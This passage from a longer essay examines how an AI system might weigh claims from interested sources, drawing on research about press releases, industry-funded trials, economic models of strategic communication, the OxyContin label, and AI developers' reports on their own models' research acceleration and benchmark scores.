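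None of these comparisons proves that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since journalists might have misread the papers in the same way on their own. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this in an experiment with 312 releases from nine British press offices. They chose releases at random and suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence. News headlines then matched the evidence in 56% of cases, against 52% without the suggestions, and the main claims in the stories showed no clear difference. The experiment was a weak test, because press offices rejected some suggestions and many releases in the comparison group were already careful. When the researchers compared releases by their actual content, the headline figures were 60% against 32%, but that comparison was not randomised.

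Exaggeration in press releases may have become less common. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report a fall in one of the three kinds, causal overstatement, after the 2014 study. But Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, found that 39 of 61 releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head, used more strongly causal wording than the papers' abstracts. Their score is crude because it averages points for words such as "cause" and "linked", regardless of what the surrounding sentence means.

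These studies also complicate the choice between interested and independent sources. The scientists wrote the journal paper and usually approved the press release. Their interest was much the same in both, but other scientists had reviewed the paper before publication. A system that traced a news story to the paper would often get a more careful claim from the same interested party.

A system that read the paper itself would also be more likely to learn who paid for the research. Sumner, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases*, found that 94% of papers in their 2011 sample named a funder, but only 29% of press releases and 9% of news stories did. When a study's authors had declared a conflict of interest, only four of 380 news stories mentioned it. A system that read only the independent accounts would usually have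 had no way to know about the funding or the conflicts.

### Reviews with a shared fault

Medical reviews can share an origin too, because many draw on the same trials. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included their data. Recalculating 3,902 meta-analyses from those reviews without the retracted trials changed the direction of the result in 8.4% of them, for example from benefit to harm, and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Meta-analyses of few studies were the most affected.

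These percentages apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial. Even so, 68 reviews with distorted conclusions informed 157 guideline documents, so a system that found a review and three guidelines in agreement might be counting one bad trial four times. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026), only 5% of affected reviews were corrected after a retraction.

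Removing sources with a commercial interest would have done little about this, since industry had funded only 34 of the 1,330 trials.

### Writers with stakes of their own, and subjects without independent writers

A newspaper that depends on local advertising may go easy on local businesses, and it may have to cover other companies that its owner holds. Some groups are set up to look independent. Wikipedia's essay gives the hypothetical example of a grassroots organization that praises a petrochemical company and is funded by anonymous corporate money. Medical journals sell space in supplements sponsored by industry groups, sometimes without proper peer review, and the only visible sign that an article appeared in a supplement may be an "s" added to the page number. A system that scores whole websites, as DREAM does, would give the supplement the same score as the journal.

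New or obscure subjects may have no independent account, and Wikipedia's policy is not to have articles on them. Its medical editors can report a surprising trial for a while, but should remove it if no review appears within a reasonable time. Editors can wait for a review, but a patient whose doctor has just prescribed a new drug has to decide now, and the maker's trials may be the only evidence available.

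### Checking for a shared origin, and admitting when there is no independent account

Defenders of independent accounts can reply that copying is a reason to check more carefully whether accounts are independent. Wikipedia's essay tells editors to count syndicated stories, which one agency sells to many outlets, as a single source, and to look for the press release behind any article that reads like one. An AI system could do some of this automatically by comparing figures, quotations and wording across accounts, then counting origins instead of pages. Counting origins is especially important because repetition can sway language models. For medical reviews, the system could check the included trials against a database of retractions.

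An account that starts from the same source as another can still add new evidence, as when a journalist begins with a press release but then asks a rival scientist to criticise the study. The system therefore has to work out what each writer added. It will sometimes fail, because two reporters who attended the same private briefing may write very different stories and never mention the briefing.

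If the system finds no independent account, it can still answer. Howick and colleagues, in the Oxford table's *Introductory Document* (2011), point out that doctors can use the table's levels even when no systematic review exists. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Levels of Evidence (March 2009)* similarly advises doctors with flawed evidence to "give the advice, but alert the advisees to the flaws". For the new drug, that means reporting the maker's results and adding that the search found no outside review. The system should not claim that none exists, because Weiss warns that research tools are poor at proving absence.

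These warnings are useful only if the system saves them for claims that the source's stake could plausibly distort. A patient should know that only the maker has tested whether Dr Foster's pills work, but doesn't need a warning that only the maker has confirmed they are purple.

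## The case for weighing each claim by what the speaker gains

Dr Foster has a strong reason to say his pills work even if they don't, but no reason to say they are purple if they are green. For this reason, people who reject every fixed ranking of sources want an AI system to ask how likely the speaker would be to make each claim if it were false, and to discount the claim accordingly.

### A layperson's evidence about experts

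In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about a subject the novice can't judge. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what others think of their competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that policy makers consider much the same five kinds of evidence.

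Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other and nothing else to go on, she should put more trust in the other. A strong track record or a better argument could outweigh the bias. Goldman also points out that a biased expert may be sincere. An expert witness whom defendants regularly hire needs a reputation for strong testimony, and that need can affect what she honestly believes. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

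Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can look at the sky on the day and see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. An AI system could similarly compare a company's old sales forecasts with its later results.

Counting the experts on each side is less reliable, for the same reason that counting copied news stories is. Goldman uses probability to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong.

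### How much a claim should change a reader's mind

Suppose an AI system gives a product a 60% chance of being safe before it reads the seller's page. Sellers of safe products always call them safe, and sellers of unsafe products do the same 90% of the time, because they want the sale and nobody checks. Out of 100 such products, all 60 sellers of safe ones and 36 of the 40 sellers of unsafe ones make the claim. The claim is true for 60 of those 96 sellers, so it should raise the system's estimate only slightly, to 62.5%.

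If fines and lawsuits cut the share of sellers of unsafe products who make the claim from 90% to 10%, only four of them make it. The claim is then true for 60 of the 64 sellers who make it, so the chance that it is true rises to about 0.94. The seller uses the same words and still wants the sale, but is now much less likely to make the claim if it is false.

| Sellers of unsafe products who say "safe" | Chance that the product is safe, given the claim |
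|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.625 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.99 |

If an independent laboratory misjudges one in five products, whether safe or unsafe, its verdict of "safe" raises the chance that a product is safe to 0.86. The system should therefore trust the laboratory more than a seller who faces no penalties, but less than a seller who faces heavy ones, so no fixed ranking of laboratory and seller would be right in both cases.

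The weak point is the percentage in the left column, which nobody knows for a real seller. A system would have to estimate it from the penalties, the chance of getting caught and the seller's past behaviour.

### Statements against interest

An admission is much stronger evidence than a boast. In the example, no seller of a safe product ever calls it unsafe, so an admission proves that the product is unsafe. Real sellers make mistakes, and some recall safe products out of caution. But even if 1% of sellers with safe products wrongly admitted a fault, and only 10% of those with unsafe products admitted theirs, an admission would still be right 87% of the time.

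American evidence law gives special weight to self-damaging statements for the same reason. Under Rule 804(b)(3), a court can hear some of them even when the speaker can't testify. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had found cocaine in a man's rented car. He admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Williamson. The Supreme Court held that the rule covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker. A suspect can gain by blaming someone else, so his honesty about his own role doesn't make the rest credible.

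An AI system could divide a company's recall notice in the same way. The admission that the brakes failed is credible because it hurts the company. The explanation that a supplier caused the failure helps the company, so it needs support from another source. Some admissions hurt the company less than they appear to, since a company may confess to a small fault to make its other claims more believable.

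### What economists expect interested speakers to say

Economists have studied what interested speakers will say when their listeners know their motives. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into two groups. In one, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. The other covers *cheap talk*, meaning statements that speakers lose nothing by making and that nobody can check.

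In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed cheap talk between a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver can learn more when the two want similar things.

Suppose a product's quality is a score from 0 to 100, and buyers consider every score equally likely. The seller wants them to overestimate the score by ten points, but no more, because badly disappointed buyers return their purchases. Any exact score the seller states is then useless to buyers. If they believed it, a seller whose product scores 50 would say 60, and once they learned to subtract ten, he would say 70.

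But buyers can believe a seller who says only whether his score is "below 30" or "above 30". They guess 15 if he says "below 30" and 65 if he says "above 30". A seller whose score is exactly 30 wants them to guess 40, and both guesses miss that by 25 points, so he has no reason to prefer either statement. Sellers with lower scores do better by saying "below 30", and those with higher scores by saying "above 30", so all of them tell the truth. If the seller wanted buyers to overestimate his score by only two points, he could divide the scale into five ranges and still be believed when he said which one his score was in. If he wanted them to overestimate by 25 points or more, they could learn nothing from him.

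Most advertisers want buyers to think as highly of the product as possible, so uncheckable praise such as "a superb vacuum" should barely affect an AI system's answer.

When buyers can check what a seller says, they can also learn from what he leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. He knows how many are in each box, and he can't lie because buyers will count them later. If he labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he leaves the label blank, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even when it is low.

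*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide any of several pieces of data about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman hides is bad, so the salesman hides nothing that matters.

This result depends on assumptions that often fail:

- *The seller can't lie.* Buyers can count apples, but Grossman notes that they can't easily verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world.
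- *The buyer knows that something is missing.* Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding data. A reader of the Kremlin's pages on Putin's presidency often can't.
- *The buyer can take in everything.* Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the data, and found that the salesman may then report only the most favourable pieces. If a drug maker has run eight trials and a summary has room for three, the reader should assume that the other five went no better than the worst of those three. She can do this only if she knows that there were eight.

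When buyers can't verify quality, they can look at what the seller will guarantee. Under Grossman's assumptions, a buyer should take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of lower quality. Real sellers also limit warranties because some customers misuse the product, so a limited warranty is weaker evidence of low quality than it is in Grossman's theory.

A buyer who isn't sceptical enough may get help from the seller's rivals. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out the truth. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows what the parties know and want may not need competition, because her suspicion is enough to make a single party disclose. A naive decision-maker can still reach the right decision if the parties' interests are opposed strongly enough,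 because one side will then want to publish any fact the other would like to hide.

This gives AI systems a reason to read a rival's sales leaflet, which would come near the bottom of most rankings. The leaflet is a good place to look for a drug's faults, if the system checks them. But a rival can only report faults it knows about, and it rarely has the maker's patient records. Competition also doesn't help when rivals share an interest. Two companies that sell the same type of drug both lose if patients learn of a side effect that the whole type causes, so neither has much reason to mention it.

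### A model of the speaker's motives

The worked example took as given how often sellers of unsafe products say "safe". Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, derive that kind of figure from the speaker's motives. In their model, the speaker tries to maximise a weighted average of two rewards:

R_Joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

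Here *a* is an action the listener might take, such as buying the product. R_L(a) is the listener's reward from the action, and R_S(a) is the speaker's. λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (he cares only about himself) to 1 (he cares only about the listener). R_Joint(a) is the action's total value to the speaker.

The speaker then chooses what to say:

P_S(u) ∝ exp[β × Σ R_Joint(a) × π(a | u)]

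P_S(u) is the probability that the speaker makes the statement *u*, and π(a | u) is the probability that an unsuspecting listener who hears *u* will take action *a*. Σ sums over all the actions open to the listener, and β sets how reliably the speaker picks the statement that serves him best. "Exp" is the exponential function, and ∝ means "proportional to". The probabilities are scaled so that they add up to 1 across all possible statements.

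A vigilant listener reasons backwards from the statement to her own reward:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_L, R_S, λ) × P(R_L) × P(R_S) × P(λ)

The left side is what she believes about her reward after hearing *u*. The first term on the right is the probability that the speaker would have said *u* if the rewards and his benevolence had particular values. The other three are what she believed about her reward, his reward and his benevolence before he spoke. If she is unsure about his reward or his benevolence, she averages over the possibilities.

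The seller from the worked example fits into this model. Suppose the buyer gets a reward of 1 for buying a safe product or avoiding an unsafe one, the seller gets 1 for a sale, and an unsuspecting buyer always follows the seller's advice. Suppose also that β is 10, the value Oktar and colleagues used in their simulations. If λ is 0.39, a seller with an unsafe product values saying "safe" at 0.61 and admitting the truth at 0.39, and he says "safe" about 90% of the time. A more benevolent seller, with a λ of 0.61, says it about 10% of the time. Penalties can have the same effect as benevolence. If expected fines reduce the first seller's gain from a dishonest sale from 1 to 0.28, he also lies only about 10% of the time.

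Oktar and colleagues compared the model with the judgments of 77 American adults. Each participant imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card, and then learned that the adviser would earn a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted advisers more when the advisers seemed altruistic, and were more wary when the advisers stood to gain.

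*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) repeated the test with 626 people and added advice about houses and medicines. The average answers for the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive followed the model closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. But a much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from their benevolence, explained the individual answers about equally well.

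A second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two explanations by making the adviser's gain benefit the listener too. For example, the adviser and the new cardholder would split the bonus equally. Participants trusted the recommendation more as the bonus grew, as the model predicts, whereas the simple rule predicts that they would trust it less. The researchers had excluded 83 people who did not understand that the two rewards rose together, so the result applies to people who do understand this.

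A stake isn't always a reason to doubt a source. A fund manager who has put her own savings into her fund has a large stake in it, but she will lose money alongside her clients if it does badly. A system that marked down every interested party would treat her the same as a salesman on commission.

### Three objections

The most obvious difficulty is that stakes are often hidden. *Living with Ignorance* (Guerrero 2016) asks what laypeople should do if they don't know which experts are biased, or if all of them are. Goldman argues, however, that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. The calculation also works when the stakes are uncertain. If the system thinks a seller is equally likely to face heavy penalties or none, it can average the 10% and the 90%, and the claim then raises the chance that the product is safe from 0.6 to 0.75. Preferring independent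 sources doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a system must know who has a stake to tell who is independent.

This reply doesn't cover a bias that a whole field shares. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders because the field needs funding, and he concedes that novices will find this hard to detect. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues for giving up Goldman's problem altogether. Supporters of weighing motives can answer that a system only has to make fewer mistakes than it would with a fixed ranking, even if it leaves some disputes between experts unsettled.

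Critics can also object that judgment is less predictable than a rule. If a developer tells a system to put official sources first, anyone can check whether it did. A system that weighs motives might rate a seller as reliable one day and unreliable the next, and users would struggle to find out why. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the system fixed questions to answer: who gains if readers believe the claim, who could check it, what the speaker would lose if it were false, and whether the speaker has been wrong before. The system can show its answers and depart from a default ranking only for a stated reason, much as American courts admit public records unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy.

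When the ranking rules are predictable, a company can put its claims wherever the system will trust them most. But weighing each claim by what the speaker gains depends on models judging motives well. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested did this far better in simple invented scenarios than with real sponsored advertisements.

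The last objection to general suspicion is that it discards true claims. In the worked example, even without penalties, 60 of the 96 sellers who say "safe" are telling the truth, so a system that treated them all as liars would be wrong more often than right. With heavy penalties, it would be wrong about 60 of 64.

How much the system should discount a seller's claim that a product is safe depends on how often sellers would make that claim if it were false. The seller's wish to be believed isn't enough to justify a discount, since sellers of safe products have the same wish. The calculation also never justifies treating sellers as liars. In the example, the claim "safe" might not raise the system's confidence, but it can't lower it.

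An interested party's figure can be useful even when it may be slanted. A drug maker has a reason to understate how many patients get headaches from its drug and little reason to exaggerate the number. If it reports 3%, an AI system can tell a patient that the true figure is probably at least 3%.

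## How far companies and issuers bend their own documents

An AI system needs some idea of how often companies slant their claims to judge how much to discount them. The best measurements come from medicine. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, and trials of similar drugs are alike enough to compare, so researchers can sort trials by funder and count how many had favorable results. Researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

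### Who paid for the trial

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It gathered 75 studies, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared research sponsored by the maker of a drug or device with research funded in other ways. Lundh and colleagues pooled the results as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference between the two groups.

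| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on benefit | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

Favourable results on benefit were therefore 27% more common when the maker paid for the study. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to show whether sponsored studies understated them. An earlier version of the review, covering 48 studies, found that they did, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, but the update did not confirm this.

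The last row is surprising. Reviewers normally judge a trial with a checklist: whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether anyone could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug (blinding), how many patients dropped out, and whether the report left out planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these points and better on blinding. The checklist therefore doesn't explain why their results were more favourable, and an AI system that graded trials by it would not detect the problem.

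*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern in 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials whose full protocol was public were no less likely to favour the sponsor.

A checklist tests whether researchers ran a trial properly, but a company can properly run a trial that it expects its own drug to win. It might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and found that about 90% of those with a company sponsor favoured the sponsor's drug. Their paper is titled *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Those three findings can't all be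 right as a general ranking, even if every number in every trial is accurate.

Companies can also choose which trials to publish. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of 74 trials with what journals published about them. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive result, and three were reported as not positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the agency had judged only 51% positive.

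The agency's reviews relied on data the same companies had submitted. The companies had to send the agency all the trials, but they could choose what to send to journals. A system asked how well an antidepressant works should therefore look for the regulator's review of the trials as well as the published papers. It can get a much better answer this way without finding a less interested party.

Sponsored results may still usually be right. If favourable results are 1.27 times as common in sponsored studies as in others, about 21% of the favourable sponsored results are surplus, and the other 79% are what one would expect from other funders too. Some of the surplus may not come from bias, because companies prefer to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. A system that ignored every sponsored trial would lose far more true results than false ones.

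The lower agreement between results and conclusions suggests that a summary written from the results is probably safer than one written from the authors' conclusions. This matters for AI systems because slanted abstracts can mislead them.

### Food and social media

The evidence on nutrition is thinner. The most quoted figure comes from a 2007 study of soft drinks, juice and milk by Lesser and colleagues. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, cite it as showing that studies funded entirely by industry were seven times more likely to reach favourable conclusions. But the figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates differences when the outcome is common, and its confidence interval ran from about 1.3 to 46. In *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016) pooled the nutrition research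 and found a risk ratio of 1.31 for favourable conclusions. That is close to the figure for drugs, but its confidence interval just included 1.

Reviews of research can have the same slant, although most rankings of medical evidence put them first. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors. All four reviews funded by rival industries reached unfavourable conclusions. The numbers are tiny, but a system that read one review from each side could at least detect that the question was in dispute.

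Funding is harder to study in social media research than in medicine, where papers usually declare it, because social media papers often don't. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, then searched public records for the authors' links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted a link if an author had worked for one of the companies, taken its money or collaborated with its staff within the period covered by the journal's disclosure policy. They found that 49% of the papers had a tie to industry, but one was visible anywhere in the paper in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

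About a third of the papers with an academic editor had one with a recent link to industry, and none of the published papers mentioned it. After adding an estimate for anonymous peer reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues concluded that only about one paper in five was free of industry ties at every stage. The true share may be even lower, because when they compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

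These are counts of ties, which are much weaker evidence of bias than slanted results. Writing one paper with a Microsoft researcher three years ago would count. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who disclose some small ties of their own in detail, did not test whether papers with ties reached different findings on the same question. They did find that ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. They can't say whether the companies changed what scientists studied or picked scientists who already preferred those subjects.

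Either way, an AI system that summarised the field would reproduce the imbalance. Even if it weighed each paper fairly, it could still say too much about careless users and too little about platform design. The papers with industry ties also got roughly twice the attention of the others, including more citations on Wikipedia and in policy documents, so a system that treats popularity as a sign of quality would make the imbalance worse.

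### The OxyContin label

A company's claim is harder to discount when it appears in a document a regulator has approved. The best-known example is one sentence on the original label of OxyContin, a painkiller Purdue Pharma began selling in the United States in 1996.

Each OxyContin tablet contained a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid, and released it over about 12 hours. Purdue wanted doctors to prescribe it for ordinary long-lasting pain as well as for cancer, but many doctors feared causing addiction. The label that the Food and Drug Administration approved in December 1995 addressed that fear by stating that delayed absorption, as provided by OxyContin, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", meaning the risk that people will misuse it.

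The sentence didn't specify who believed this, or on what evidence. In *The Family That Built an Empire of Pain* (2017), the journalist Patrick Radden Keefe reported that Purdue had conducted no clinical studies of how addictive the drug might be or how likely people were to abuse it. The agency later said it had relied partly on experience with Purdue's earlier slow-release morphine tablet, which doctors had prescribed since 1987 with few reports of abuse. Accounts differ on whether the sentence was first written by Purdue or by the agency's reviewer, who later took a job at the company.

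The same label undermined this claim by warning that anyone who broke, chewed or crushed the tablets could absorb a potentially fatal dose at once. Delayed absorption therefore protected only people who swallowed the tablets whole, and people who misused the drug soon learned to crush them and snort or inject the powder. The warning was correct, though it went against Purdue's interest, and it showed why the reassurance that helped Purdue was wrong.

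American law generally limits a drug company's advertising to claims consistent with the label. The approved sentence was therefore commercially valuable, because it let Purdue's sales representatives present the low risk of abuse as something the government had accepted. In 2007 Purdue's affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to a federal crime and admitted that some of its staff, intending to defraud or mislead, had marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. OxyContin sales had grown from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000, according to *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (Van Zee, 2009).

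The agency removed the sentence in July 2001 and added its strongest type of warning, which stated that oxycodone's potential for abuse was similar to morphine's. For more than five years before that, anyone who checked the official label would have found the reassurance.

No one can say how many deaths that one sentence caused, but there is better evidence about the effects of the drug and its marketing as a whole. When OxyContin was launched, five states required doctors to use triplicate forms to prescribe strong opioids, and Purdue marketed the drug less there because it expected doctors to avoid the paperwork. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2022) found that these states received about half as much OxyContin per person as the others in the years after the launch, and that their overdose deaths grew more slowly for decades.

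Suppose a doctor could have asked an AI system in 1998 whether OxyContin was less open to abuse than other opioids. A system that put official documents first would have answered yes and quoted the label accurately. One that preferred independent accounts would have found few, and some of those would have come from doctors whom Purdue paid to speak. A system that checked what the seller gained could not have established whether the label's claim was true, but it could have flagged that the claim helped the company, named no study and didn't fit the warning about crushing. An honest answer would have been that the label expressed a belief and that the search had found no trial testing it.

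### AI developers on their own models

AI developers are the main source of information about their own models, and people often ask AI systems about AI. Much of the academic literature also has ties to the companies. Bosten and Kleinberg checked 58,687 papers on language technology from 2000 to 2024 and found that 28% had at least one author with an industry affiliation, rising to more than a third in 2024. The field's main conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

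Without a developer's help, outsiders can barely study how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for this speedup in its safety policy. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

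Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It said it was less confident of this than before because its best internal tests were struggling to keep up with the models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version, where the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that the rate was 1.97 times the old one, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated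 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it judged that the report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is not yet two, and an AI system that checked it against the private figures would have found nothing false. But the sentence would still have left readers thinking the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own staff believed.

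METR's fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on the same day in November as its review. Between mid-August and late October, METR staff spent the working hours of about 2.5 full-time employees on the study inside Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 people. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR called this access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But METR did not get to try the unreleased models, and did not ask to. Anthropic could refuse requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

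Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence was a combined benchmark score, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

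Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and outsiders have no way to tell whether it is the real one.

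METR is therefore less independent than the title of its study suggests. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it did use free access to the company's models. It chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled which evidence it could publish. METR also depends on companies for continued access, and it acknowledged that it could lose that access by criticising redactions. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed all of this, which helps readers weigh its conclusions, but they still can't see the redacted evidence.

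The number of redactions in a review would be a poor measure of its independence. METR's October review of a different part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published without redactions, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they had seen much less that was worth redacting.

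It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic benefits from reporting faster progress. Doing so might impress investors, but it could also bring the company closer to its own safety threshold and attract regulators. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of their real productivity gain. A rule that always discounted developers' claims would discount this figure a second time.

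A company can reach the right conclusion with a poor argument. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of other evidence. It found the report's own argument inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic's summary of that survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

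### A score that outsiders could not reproduce

A developer chooses what to test and how, even for benchmark scores, which look more objective than estimates of research speed. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had passed 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the model and found that it solved about 10%.

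There is no sign that OpenAI invented its figure. It had tested a different version of o3 from the one it later sold, and had used much more computing power. Epoch also used a newer and larger set of problems. At the announcement, OpenAI's research chief mentioned "aggressive" computing settings, and the company's chart included a lower score close to the one Epoch later found. But people repeated the higher score, which came from the version that was never sold.

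Epoch had a conflict of interest. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, and Epoch disclosed the funding only on the day OpenAI announced o3. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open. It still published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, which it could do because OpenAI had no control over that test.

If a user asks how good o3 was at mathematics, "25%" is a poor answer even with a link to OpenAI's announcement. The answer needs to include who ran the test, which version they tested and how much computing power it used. If nobody outside the company has repeated the test, the system should mention that.

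### Audited figures and the pages around them

Companies have less freedom in some documents than in others. In the United States, a company must file a registration statement called an S-1 before selling shares to the public, and this exposes it to lawsuits from investors much as an annual report does. Cotra reports that Anthropic warned in its S-1 in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Legal liability may have encouraged this plainer wording, but three months had also passed since the August report, and METR had published its assessment in that time.

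Auditors add a further check, but only on a company's financial statements, which report figures such as revenue, profit and debts. They can ask to see the invoices and bank records behind those figures. No comparable check exists for a press release or a benchmark chart. Audits don't stop all fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year and that only a third of it comes to light. They based this on the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to hire new auditors who looked harder. Even on that estimate, most large companies' filings are honest in most years.

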